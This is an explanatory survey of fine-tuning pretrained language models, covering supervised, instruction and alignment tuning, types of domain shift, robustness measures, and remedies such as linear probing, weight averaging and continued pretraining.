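# Fine-tuning pretrained language models: what instruction tuning and alignment tuning add, what they cost, and how they hold up under domain shift

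## What is fine-tuning, and what is domain shift?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into a tool for one job, such as sorting medical records, or into an assistant that answers requests. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so its effects persist in every later use. Some of those uses will differ from anything in the tuning data in subject, task or circumstances, and this difference is called domain shift. A model that improved on its tuning data may perform better or worse under domain shift than it did before tuning.

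### From text to a base model

A language model processes text as tokens, indivisible units that may be characters, parts of words, symbols or whole words, depending on the system (Naveed, Khan and colleagues, 2023, *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models*). Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. For example, Apertus 1.0, an open model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, has 131,072. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given all the text before it.

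Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually comes next in its training text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token. Apertus 1.0 was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, according to Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) in *Apertus 1.5*, the report on its successor. Pretraining produces a base model, which *Controllable AI* (2026) describes as fluent and broadly knowledgeable but not yet adapted to any particular task. A base model may answer a question or continue with more questions, since lists of questions also occur in its training text. Naveed and colleagues note that such models often fail to follow the user's intent, and that they do worse on a bare request than on one with a few worked examples.

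### Fine-tuning as more training

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and continues training on a smaller, chosen set of data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the data are prompts paired with responses, and the model learns to reproduce the responses. For a prompt x and a response of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the loss that training reduces is

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)]

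Suppose the response has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.92.

The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that only the response counts toward it and the prompt serves as context. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes how the developers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, trained it on whole conversations and used a mask to leave the user's turns out of the loss. The Apertus team also masks what software tools return, so that the model learns to use a tool's output without learning to make it up.

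SFT does not reward an equally good answer in different words. Reinforcement learning can, because the model writes its own responses and is updated using a score for each one. Training on text the model has just produced is called on-policy.

Researchers disagree about how much SFT can add. *Controllable AI* treats it mainly as a way to elicit and format abilities the model already has from pretraining. In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) say it can either shift probability among behaviors already within the model's reach or bring within reach behaviors that the model would almost never have produced. Under domain shift, there is more reason to expect much of the benefit to carry over to new subjects if SFT mostly formats existing abilities than if it teaches something new from a narrow set of examples.

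Either way, training moves the model's output probabilities away from where they began. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a tuned model P and a reference model Q, it is the sum, over all possible outputs, of P's probability times the logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's. Take a prompt with two possible answers, yes and no. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the tuned model gives 0.9 to yes and 0.1 to no. Then

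KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

Identical models have a divergence of zero. If the tuned model's probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence would be 0.64. The order of the models also matters, and measuring from the reference model to the tuned one gives 0.51 for the first example.

KL divergence can also be used during training to limit how far the model moves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, scores responses as human raters would. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained their models on that score minus 0.05 times the KL divergence from the SFT model. In the yes-or-no example, the penalty would be about 0.018, so a small gain in reward would outweigh it. The penalty applies only to training prompts, so it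 does not directly limit how far the model moves on other prompts.

### Three families, and how practice mixes them

Naveed and colleagues sort fine-tuning into three families by what it is for.

Transfer learning is their name for training on data from one task to improve performance on that task. "Task fine-tuning" is a clearer label, since all three families transfer something from pretraining. Instruction tuning uses many tasks, each written as an instruction in ordinary language with a response, so that the model learns to follow requests, including for tasks absent from the tuning data. Alignment tuning addresses the concern that models produce false, biased or harmful text, and uses human feedback to make them helpful, honest and harmless.

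A hospital that wants short versions of its discharge notes could use any of the three kinds of fine-tuning. For task fine-tuning, it could train a model on several thousand notes paired with good summaries. It could also take an instruction-tuned model, which others have already trained on thousands of different instructions, and ask it for a summary. For alignment tuning, it could show doctors two machine-written summaries at a time, record which one they prefer, and train the model on those choices.

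These differences concern purpose and data, and one training method can serve several purposes. SFT, for example, is used for both task fine-tuning and instruction tuning. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) uses "SFT" and "instruction tuning" as synonyms, and separates them from task fine-tuning by the data each requires. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues recognize only two main approaches, instruction tuning and alignment tuning. They treat specialization as part of instruction tuning, so they include Med-PaLM, which Google researchers tuned on medical datasets, in that category. In *Beyond Static Models* (2026), "fine-tuning" means only the instruction stage, and alignment is a separate stage after it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues classify methods by whether the training text comes from outside sources or from the current model,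 rather than by purpose. Under this scheme, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model, usually belongs with SFT because the pairs already exist when training begins. RLHF belongs in the other category, although it has the same aim as DPO.

Current systems go through several kinds of tuning in sequence. Apertus 1.5, for example, has an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter version. Its developers first continued pretraining the 1.0 models, on about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. They then ran SFT on roughly 159 billion and 155 billion tokens respectively, less than 1 percent of the tokens each model had been trained on by then. Next they ran another round of SFT on long documents, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (in which a program checks whether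 an answer is right), and then DPO. Only the smaller model went through a last stage, which trained it to follow a published charter of principles.

Other teams order the steps differently. The Tülu 3 recipe, as described in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), puts DPO before the verifiable rewards. Mellum 2's training goes from SFT straight to verifiable rewards and skips RLHF. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program can check the answer to every prompt in the data, so there is no need for a reward model whose errors could mislead the training. Verifiable rewards don't fit neatly into any of the three families, because they teach correctness on checkable tasks and involve no human preference.

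Pretraining can also overlap with instruction tuning. Instruction data made up 5 percent of the pretraining mix for GLM-130B, a Chinese and English model, so its "base model" had already been trained on instructions. A comparison between a base model and a finished assistant therefore shows only the joint effect of several stages. Attributing the difference to one stage requires the checkpoints in between, which the Apertus team publishes.

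### Five kinds of domain shift

"Domain" has no precise definition in this literature. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of 449 papers, uses the word to mean a collection of texts with its own topics or style, such as fiction, telephone calls or biomedical articles. That is too narrow for tuned models, because the task, the user and the surroundings can also change, so it helps to distinguish five kinds of shift.

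| Kind of shift | Example |
|---|---|
| New subject or style | A model tuned to summarize Reddit posts has to summarize news articles. |
| New task or rule | A model tuned to label sentences as positive or negative has to label them as toxic or harmless. |
| New wording of the instruction | "Summarize this article" becomes "What are the main points here?" |
| New raters or preferences | A model tuned on the choices of people who like short answers serves lawyers who want every caveat. |
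| New setting | A model tuned on short chats works alone for hours, running programs and reading their output. |

Hupkes and colleagues classify shifts by whether they change the distribution of inputs, p(x), or the rule that links inputs to correct outputs, p(y|x). If only the inputs change, the shift is a covariate shift. Replacing Reddit posts with news is a standard example. Rewording an instruction is another, since the right answer stays the same but the wording is unfamiliar to the model. If the rule changes while the inputs stay the same, they call it label shift. A new task causes label shift, and so do new raters, since two groups of people can judge the same response differently. A new setting usually changes both the inputs and the rule.

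A robust model keeps giving the answers it learned to give under covariate shift, but under label shift doing so is the error, and a model with no sign that the rule has changed can hardly avoid it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) suggests that a changed rule may call for fine-tuning on new examples. Hupkes and colleagues point to another option for language models, which is to state the task in the prompt. "Is this sentence toxic?" and "Is this sentence positive?" are different inputs, so a change of rule becomes a change of input and need not require retraining. Instruction tuning relies on this. New preferences are harder to handle this way because a prompt seldom specifies whose taste should govern the answer. Kirk and colleagues trained their reward model for summaries on about 64,000 comparisons by hired annotators who worked from a list of criteria. If a later user would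 have drawn up a different list, the model has no way to learn that from the user's request.

Real cases can span more than one row of the table. The phrase "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. The change of subject changes the correct label, even though the task is still sentiment classification.

When a model moves from chat to autonomous work, a small early choice can lead it into situations that its tuning data never contained, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. This has more chances to happen the longer the model works without a person correcting it. The tuning data may also contain few long exchanges. Of the 3.7 million text examples in the Apertus 1.5 SFT mix, only about 30,000 have three or more turns.

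The size of a domain shift matters as well as its kind. According to *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, language models handle mild changes in input fairly well because their training text is broad, but their performance can drop abruptly when the input moves to another language or to highly specialized jargon.

### Outside which data?

Researchers call test data in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when they do not. The second label is hard to apply literally when a model was pretrained on much of the public web. Kirk and colleagues tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on Reddit posts and tested it on news from CNN and the Daily Mail. But LLaMA had been pretrained on a large corpus of web text, and news is common on the web, so the test data were new only relative to the tuning data.

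That relative sense is the one fine-tuning research can use. Hupkes and colleagues identify the "locus" of a shift, meaning the two sets of data it lies between. They distinguish a shift between fine-tuning data and test data from one between pretraining data and test data. When nobody outside a company can inspect the training data, they record the shift only as "assumed".

To test a model on data unlike anything it has seen, researchers have to build the model for that purpose. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch, letter by letter, on simple stories that GPT-4 had generated and that should contain no spelling mistakes. The researchers then put one typo into each of a chosen share of the words, which let them set the size of the shift. This gives them excellent control, but typos in a children's story are very different from a new legal domain.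 By contrast, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examines the prompts that people send to deployed models, where the shift is real but its boundary is much less clear.

A drawback of the relative sense is that a good score on news may owe little to the tuning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leaves open whether performance outside the tuning data comes mainly from pretraining or from fine-tuning, and adds that good pretraining may already have covered enough variety to make fine-tuning less essential for such performance. Kirk and colleagues also call the source unknown, but they get around part of the problem by applying different tuning methods to the same base model. All the versions share the same pretraining, so any difference between them has to come from what followed. This comparison doesn't explain the level of performance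 that all the versions reach.

### Three measures of robustness

Two studies of the same kind of shift can still disagree because they measure different things. The simplest measure is the absolute out-of-distribution score, which is the model's score on the shifted test. Another is the generalization gap, which is the in-distribution score minus the out-of-distribution score. A smaller gap means that performance dropped less under the shift.

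Ranking models by their score outside the training distribution can give the opposite order from ranking them by how far their score drops there. Suppose model A scores 60 in distribution and 30 outside, and model B scores 80 and 45. Model B has the higher score outside the distribution, but model A has the smaller drop, at 30 points compared with 35.

| | In distribution | Outside | Gap | Share of score kept |
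|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Model B | 80 | 45 | 35 | 56% |

B has the larger gap but still scores 15 points higher in the new domain, so it is the better choice there. The gap can also make weak models look good, since a model that scores 10 everywhere has a gap of zero. Dividing one score by the other, as in the last column, puts B ahead again. A claim that one method "generalizes better" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

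Open-ended tasks such as summarizing have no answer key, so researchers often compare two models by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to the other's. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge after checking that its choices were a good proxy for human ones. They also measured how the win rate changes under shift, and counted the model whose rate rises as the one that generalizes better. If B beats A on 70 percent of familiar prompts and 60 percent of unfamiliar ones, A generalizes better by that standard, although the judge still prefers B's responses more often on both sets.

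The same researchers also computed each model's win rate against a fixed reference answer, which for summaries was written by a person. This gives each model its own score on each test set, and so a gap between the two scores, but the references also change with the test set. If the reference summaries for news are easier to beat than those for Reddit posts, every model's score on news will rise and its gap will shrink, even though the models haven't changed. Comparing two models on the same pair of test sets removes much of this distortion because both are scored against the same references, but comparing gaps from different studies does not.

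## What does fine-tuning on one task's data add, and why can it fail on new domains?

Fine-tuning a model on one task's data, such as product reviews labeled positive, neutral or negative, usually raises its score by a wide margin on new examples from the same source. The gain is often smaller on examples from other sources, where training the whole model can give worse results than a method that leaves most of it unchanged.

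### Training the output layer or the whole model

A classifier built on a pretrained model has two parts. The body converts a text into a list of numbers called features. The head, a single output layer, computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of the features:

scores = Vφ(x) + b

Here φ(x) stands for the features of text x, and V and b are the head's weights. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

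Pretraining supplies the model's body but not its head, which depends on the new task's labels. The developer adds a head with random weights, runs a batch of labeled examples through the model, and computes the loss from the probability of the correct label. An optimizer then changes the weights slightly to lower the loss. This repeats until the model has gone through the dataset, usually several times.

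Linear probing trains only V and b and leaves the pretrained features unchanged, while full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. A probe is quick to train but can only reweight existing features. If those features don't distinguish sarcastic praise from sincere praise, no choice of V will separate the two, but full fine-tuning can change the features so that they differ.

Most language research systems since 2018 have been trained in two stages, first on unlabeled text and then on a task, according to *Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020). OpenAI released GPT and Google released BERT in 2018. With either model, developers could fine-tune one pretrained network for many tasks by adding little more than a new output layer, instead of designing a network for each task. In BERT, this layer uses the features at a marker placed at the start of the input.

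Prompting has since replaced much task-specific fine-tuning. In *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe prompting as the main way to apply large models to new tasks. They consider it impractical to retrain all of a large model's weights for every task, so developers who do fine-tune usually change a small number of weights, for example with LoRA. Full fine-tuning is still attractive for a narrow task with many labeled examples and many inputs to process, because a small tuned model costs less to run than a large prompted one.

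### Early tests of pretrained models under shift

BERT and its successors soon scored close to people on many standard tests, but those tests drew their questions from the same source as the training data. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on one source and tested them on another, using seven datasets. The subject or style changed between sources, such as from expert movie reviews to amateur ones, or from telephone transcripts to letters. They compared BERT-type models with older models whose only pretrained parts, if any, were vectors for single words.

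In one test, models rated how similar two sentences were in meaning, and the score was the correlation with human ratings, times 100. An older network trained on image captions fell from 75.7 to 38.3 when the sentences came from video captions. On the same shift, RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more text, went from 94.2 to 94.3. But when models trained on news headlines were tested on another set of news sentences, RoBERTa fell from 91.3 to 75.5, and the large version of BERT fell from 88.3 to 63.6. Larger models of the same type did not have smaller drops.

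Some of the gaps reflect the difficulty of the test sets. On a reading task, the smaller BERT trained on CNN stories scored 6.6 points lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN. A copy trained on the Daily Mail also did better on CNN, by 3.6 points, because the Daily Mail questions were harder.

This study gives strong evidence that pretraining helps under shift, but little evidence about whether fine-tuning helps or hurts, because all the pretrained models in it were also fine-tuned. However, *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found that the pretrained transformers were less robust than older models when part of the data was noisy. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) covers 19 models fine-tuned on nine training sets. It counts 14 successes on shifted test sets and many failures,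 so whether fine-tuned models look robust can depend on the choice of test set.

### Small tuned models against large prompted ones

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that many earlier tests of domain shift were too easy. They fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained model from Google, on Amazon reviews. It scored 90.9 percent on Amazon reviews and 92.7 percent on IMDb movie reviews, a standard test of domain shift, but only 49.9 percent on tweets.

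The BOSS benchmark covers five tasks with 20 datasets. Each task has one dataset for tuning and three for testing under shift. The shifted datasets were chosen to differ from the tuning data in source and meaning, with priority given to those on which a tuned model's score fell most.

They then compared small models tuned on each task with large models that received only prompts. The table shows scores for the small models and for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which was given an instruction but no examples. "Outside" is the average over a task's three shifted datasets, calculated here from the published scores. The last two tasks use F1, which penalizes both missed and false answers, and the others use accuracy.

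| Task | Tuned small model: in distribution | Tuned small model: outside | Prompted GPT-3.5: same tuning source | Prompted GPT-3.5: outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 85.6 | 73.3 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 | 59.6 | 76.1 | 68.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.4 | 45.5 | 68.8 | 48.9 |
| Finding names in text | 79.9 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 38.3 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 93.1 | 50.8 | 81.2 | 54.2 |

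The fine-tuned models scored higher than the prompted model on every task when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. On data from other distributions, the prompted model had the higher average on four of the five tasks, but it scored higher on only eight of the 15 individual datasets. The fine-tuned model still scored much higher on named entity recognition, where the output has to follow an exact scheme of categories.

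The design favors the prompted model in two ways. The researchers picked shifted datasets partly because a tuned model did badly on them, but they did not select datasets by GPT-3.5's performance. They also warn that the large models may have seen some of the test data in pretraining.

Comparing the same model with and without tuning shows more clearly what tuning adds. The 3-billion-parameter T5-3B scored higher after full fine-tuning than with a bare prompt on 13 of the 15 shifted datasets. On movie reviews, its score rose from 37.7 to 74.1 percent, although the tuning data were Amazon reviews. However, the untuned model was poor at following prompts, so much of this gain may come from learning what the task was. A current model that already follows prompts well has less to gain this way.

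### Learning the wrong cues

Yuan and colleagues also varied model size, training time and the amount of data to see whether models that scored better in distribution also scored better out of distribution. They usually did, but each point gained in distribution came with a gain of less than a point out of distribution, so the gap between the two scores widened.

On some tests of whether one sentence follows from another, scores on data outside the tuning distribution first fell and then rose as scores within it improved. The researchers attribute this to spurious cues, which are patterns that predict the label in the tuning data but have no real connection to it. For example, a model may learn that when two sentences share many words, one usually follows from the other. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" share all their words, yet neither follows from the other. A model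 that relies on overlap does well only on data with that pattern, but a larger model or one trained further may come closer to learning the real task.

Higher in-distribution scores always went with lower scores on one out-of-distribution test set, made up of toxic comments that an automated attack had reworded to fool classifiers. None of the five training methods tested for improving robustness consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning.

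Better training data may help more. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* reports that an 11-billion-parameter T5 model tuned on WANLI, a higher-quality dataset for the same task, was more robust on several difficult test sets than models tuned on older data.

### How full fine-tuning distorts features

Tuning can fail outside the training data even when the labels contain no misleading cues. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) attribute this to full fine-tuning changing the head and the features at the same time.

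Suppose, for example, that the correct output is the sum of two inputs, x₁ + x₂, and that pretraining has found the right feature, 1·x₁ + 1·x₂. The head multiplies this feature by a single number v, so the correct value of v is 1. In every training example, x₂ is zero.

Linear probing keeps the feature fixed and finds v = 1, which is also right for inputs where x₂ is not zero. Full fine-tuning, starting from v = 0, changes v and the feature's weights together. The weight on x₂ stays at 1, because an input that is always zero has no effect on the loss. The head v and the weight on x₁ change until their product is 1, ending at about 0.79 and 1.27 respectively if the training steps are very small. The model fits every training example, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 0.79 instead of 1, because the head was fitted to a feature that changed only along the direction present in the training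 data.

The same thing happens with many inputs. Each update to the feature weights is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights don't change in directions perpendicular to all of them. For networks with two linear layers, Kumar and colleagues prove that if the pretrained features are perfect, linear probing makes no error outside the training data, while full fine-tuning from a random head makes errors there at every point in training, so stopping early can't remove the problem.

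The experiments tested image classifiers on ten shifts, including from sketches to photographs and paintings, and from satellite images of North America to those of Africa and Europe. The averages were as follows.

| Method | In distribution | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning was about 2 points better than probing in distribution and 7 points worse out of distribution. The loss was much larger on some shifts, at 24 points for the shift away from sketches and about 18 on each of two difficult variants of ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. Full fine-tuning did better than probing on the two test sets designed to match the original data closely. It can also do better when the pretrained features are poor, because there is less worth preserving.

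Measurements of the features only partly support the theory. In one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The familiar features moved farther, as predicted, but the unfamiliar ones moved almost as far, whereas in the simple example they don't move at all.

### Probing first, then tuning

The last row of the table shows the remedy that follows from the theory. The developer first trains the head with the body frozen, then trains all the weights. In the two-input example, probing gives v = 1 and zero loss, so full fine-tuning changes nothing. In the image experiments, this two-step method moved the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning. It takes about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, because the probe adds little.

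Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extend the analysis to language classifiers. They approximate how each training step changes the features and find that the change depends on the model's remaining error and the size of the head's weights. Probing reduces the error before the features start to change. It also makes the head's weights much larger, so a small change in the features produces a large change in the scores. Their experiments on several language datasets agreed with this account.

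With large head weights, the model's probabilities no longer match how often it is right. The researchers correct this with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax. *FACT* (2026) builds on the two-step method for cases where developers choose which examples to label, and offers a version that uses LoRA in the second step.

This fix applies less directly to a language model that writes its answer as text, because the model already has a trained output layer for predicting tokens and fine-tuning doesn't start from a random head. *LP-SFT* (2026) points out that supervised tuning can still narrow such a model by favoring the example's wording over equally plausible alternatives.

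### Averaging the original and tuned weights

Fine-tuning can still reduce accuracy under shift when it starts with a working head. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, can classify pictures without tuning by comparing them with the label names, and those comparisons can serve as its first head. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned all of CLIP's image weights from that start in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6 to 86.2 percent, but average accuracy on five shifted versions fell from 73.4 to 68.6 percent.

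Their remedy was to average the two models weight by weight. If θ₀ is a weight before tuning and θ₁ the same weight afterward, the new weight is

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

With α = 0.5, accuracy was 86.8 percent on ImageNet and 76.9 percent on the shifted sets, both higher than either original model's accuracy. The result is a single model of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run.

Averaging two networks trained from different random starting weights normally gives a useless model. Averaging the original and tuned models works because tuning started from the original weights, and the models on the straight line between the two sets of weights are accurate. The two models are also good at different things. In a simpler version where only the head was tuned, the original model was more confident on most of the shifted images and the tuned model was more confident on the familiar ones,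 so a mixture tended to follow whichever was more reliable.

Averaging also reduces the risk from a bad training setting. Wortsman and colleagues found that two learning rates (the size of each training step) gave ImageNet scores within 0.3 points of each other, but scores on shifted data that differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who tested only on ImageNet could not have seen the larger difference.

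These results come from experiments on images, and the evidence from language models is mixed. The most direct support is in *OPDArena* (2026), which covers five language models after supervised tuning and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Moving the tuned weights partway back toward the base model could keep much of the gain on the tuned task while recovering accuracy outside that task. Moving the weights past their tuned values, away from the base model, often reduced accuracy even on the tuned task.

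In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) averaged the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from supervised tuning on math problems. The averaged model matched or beat the late checkpoint on a single attempt and recovered most of the variety of answers lost during training. Most of their tests used the same kind of problem as the tuning data, but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model tuned on general math, science and coding questions also improved on competition problems.

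For a much smaller model, *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports six-task averages of 0.4141 for the base model, 0.4137 for the tuned model and 0.4150 for the best mixture of the two. The report describes the difference as too small to establish a general benefit, and another mixture scored below both the base and tuned models.

*CFA* (2026) tested weight averaging on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model for images and text, after reinforcement learning on a navigation task. Mixtures of the base and tuned weights scored more than 15 points below the paper's own method on that task. The paper argues that each step back toward the base weights removes some of the new skill. Averaging needs no further training, so it is worth trying when both sets of weights are available, but the developer has to test the mixture on the tuned task as well as on unfamiliar data.

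### Continuing pretraining on the new domain

When developers know the new domain in advance, they can continue pretraining the model before using any labels. In continued pretraining, the model trains further on ordinary text from that domain with its original objective. Gururangan and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, which learns by filling in masked words. They trained separate versions on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews, using 2 to 8 billion tokens for each, and then fine-tuned each version on two classification tasks from its domain.

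| Task | Ordinary RoBERTa | After relevant text | After irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Purpose of citations in computer science | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| Partisan news | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| News topics | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Sentiment of movie reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

The scores are F1, averaged over five runs. The benefit was largest for a scientific domain whose vocabulary differed from RoBERTa's original training text, and small or absent for news topics, which that text already covered well. The last column controls for the effect of simply training on more text. Irrelevant text usually made the model worse, though it helped a little on both computer science tasks. The partisan news result is weak evidence, because that test set has only 65 articles and the scores varied widely between runs.

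A version that needs less compute trains only on the unlabeled text of the task's training set. It improved performance on all eight tasks and beat the broader domain training on five. Combining the two gave the best score on seven.

Continued pretraining addresses a different shift than probing and averaging do. The labeled examples and the test examples in each task came from the same source, so the only shift was between the original pretraining data and the task data. The results therefore show that it can adapt a model to a distant domain, but not that the tuned model would still perform well if the inputs then came from another domain.

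### Tuning a model that is already an assistant

Developers now often start from an instruction-tuned model, and further training on a narrow dataset can damage what the earlier tuning added. In *Shadow-FT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) further trained instruction-tuned Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models on 2,000 general examples and tested them on 19 math, coding and reasoning benchmarks. The average score fell from 68.0 to 65.7 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model but rose from 54.8 to 56.0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

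Their alternative uses both the base model and the assistant built from it. They tune the base model, calculate how much each weight changed, and add those changes to the assistant:

new assistant = assistant + (tuned base − base)

This is possible because the two models have the same structure and nearly the same weights. An earlier method, Chat Vector, used a similar approach with continued pretraining. Its developers trained the base version of Llama 2 on Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference between the weights of the original chat and base models so that it could follow instructions.

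For the small Qwen model, adding the base model's changes gave an average of 69.4, higher than both the original assistant and the directly tuned one. The difference was larger with specialized data. Tuning Llama-3.1-8B's assistant directly on 2,000 coding examples with LoRA lowered its average on three coding benchmarks from 50.9 to 41.5, while adding the base model's changes instead gave 51.7. The researchers used one learning rate for all the specialized datasets, and a lower one might have done less damage to the directly tuned model.

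## What does instruction tuning add?

Instruction tuning lets a model attempt a new task from its description alone, whereas developers have to retune a single-task model for each new task. Experiments since 2021 leave little doubt that this works, but researchers still disagree about whether instruction tuning teaches new abilities or makes abilities from pretraining easier to use.

### Collecting instructions and responses

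The survey *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three sources of instruction data: people who write the instructions and responses, a stronger model that answers a set of instructions (distillation), and a model that generates data for its own training.

Early projects often saved labor by converting datasets that already existed. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, did this for FLAN, a Google model. One of their translation examples looks like this before and after formatting:

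| | Input | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The dog runs. | Le chien court. |
| After | Please translate this sentence to French: "The dog runs." | Le chien court. |

An unformatted input, such as a sentence about a dog, contains no instruction to translate it, so a model could just as well continue the story. Wei and colleagues wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, with gaps for the text of each example. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so a dataset of labeled movie reviews also produced requests to write a review.

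Another way to build instruction data is to start from the responses. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, took documents from the web, had a model write an instruction that each document could answer, and kept the best pairs. After two rounds, their fine-tuned LLaMA ranked first on a public leaderboard among LLaMA-based models that had not used distillation.

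### The chat template

An assistant also has to distinguish the speakers in a conversation, which it receives as a single sequence of tokens. A chat template identifies each speaker by wrapping their message in special markers. For the translation example, the sequence would be a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, a marker that closes the turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the French sentence, and an end marker.

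When someone uses the model, the software supplies everything up to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there, and the software stops it when it produces the end marker. Base models have not learned to respond and stop in this way. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found that untuned GPT-3 usually wrote irrelevant and repetitive text and did not stop at the right point.

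### Which tokens count toward the loss

Instruction tuning normally leaves the prompt out of the loss, as *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes. Otherwise long prompts could dominate training. If a 200-token article comes with a 20-token summary, 91 percent of the tokens belong to the article, which the model will never have to write.

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, tested whether ignoring the prompt entirely is the best choice. They gave prompt tokens a weight λp and response tokens a weight λr:

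L = −[λp × (sum of log p over prompt tokens) + λr × (sum of log p over response tokens)] / N

N is the number of tokens with nonzero weight. The usual loss has λp = 0 and λr = 1, while setting both to 1 treats the data like ordinary pretraining text. The researchers tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which gives 35 usable pairs. They applied each pair to five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three instruction datasets, producing 525 tuned models. They scored each model on five benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, conversation and instruction following that a program can check.

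The usual loss did not give the best average score for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The best pair of weights gave an average relative gain of 6.55 percent over it. The gain was below 5 percent in nine combinations and above 10 percent in the other six.

These figures probably exaggerate how much worse the usual loss is. The researchers picked the best of 35 settings on the same benchmarks they used to report the gain, and the best of 35 would beat any fixed setting even if the differences were due to chance. When they trained every model further with DPO, the weights that had been best beforehand still beat the usual loss, but only by 2.44 percent.

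Their counts also give some support for ignoring the prompt. Only five of the 35 pairs (14 percent) have a prompt weight of zero, yet those pairs gave the best score in more than 40 percent of the 75 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Masking the prompt is therefore a reasonable default, though a developer who can do a few extra runs may get better results with other weights. Lower response weights also made models less sensitive to misspellings and to rewordings that didn't change a prompt's meaning.

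### Testing on tasks the model has not seen

FLAN started from a base model with 137 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type, then tuned a separate model for each cluster they tested, leaving that cluster out of the tuning data. To test entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), they removed every entailment dataset and also every paraphrase dataset, because the two tasks are similar. Removing only one entailment dataset would have been a weaker test, since the model could have practiced entailment on the others.

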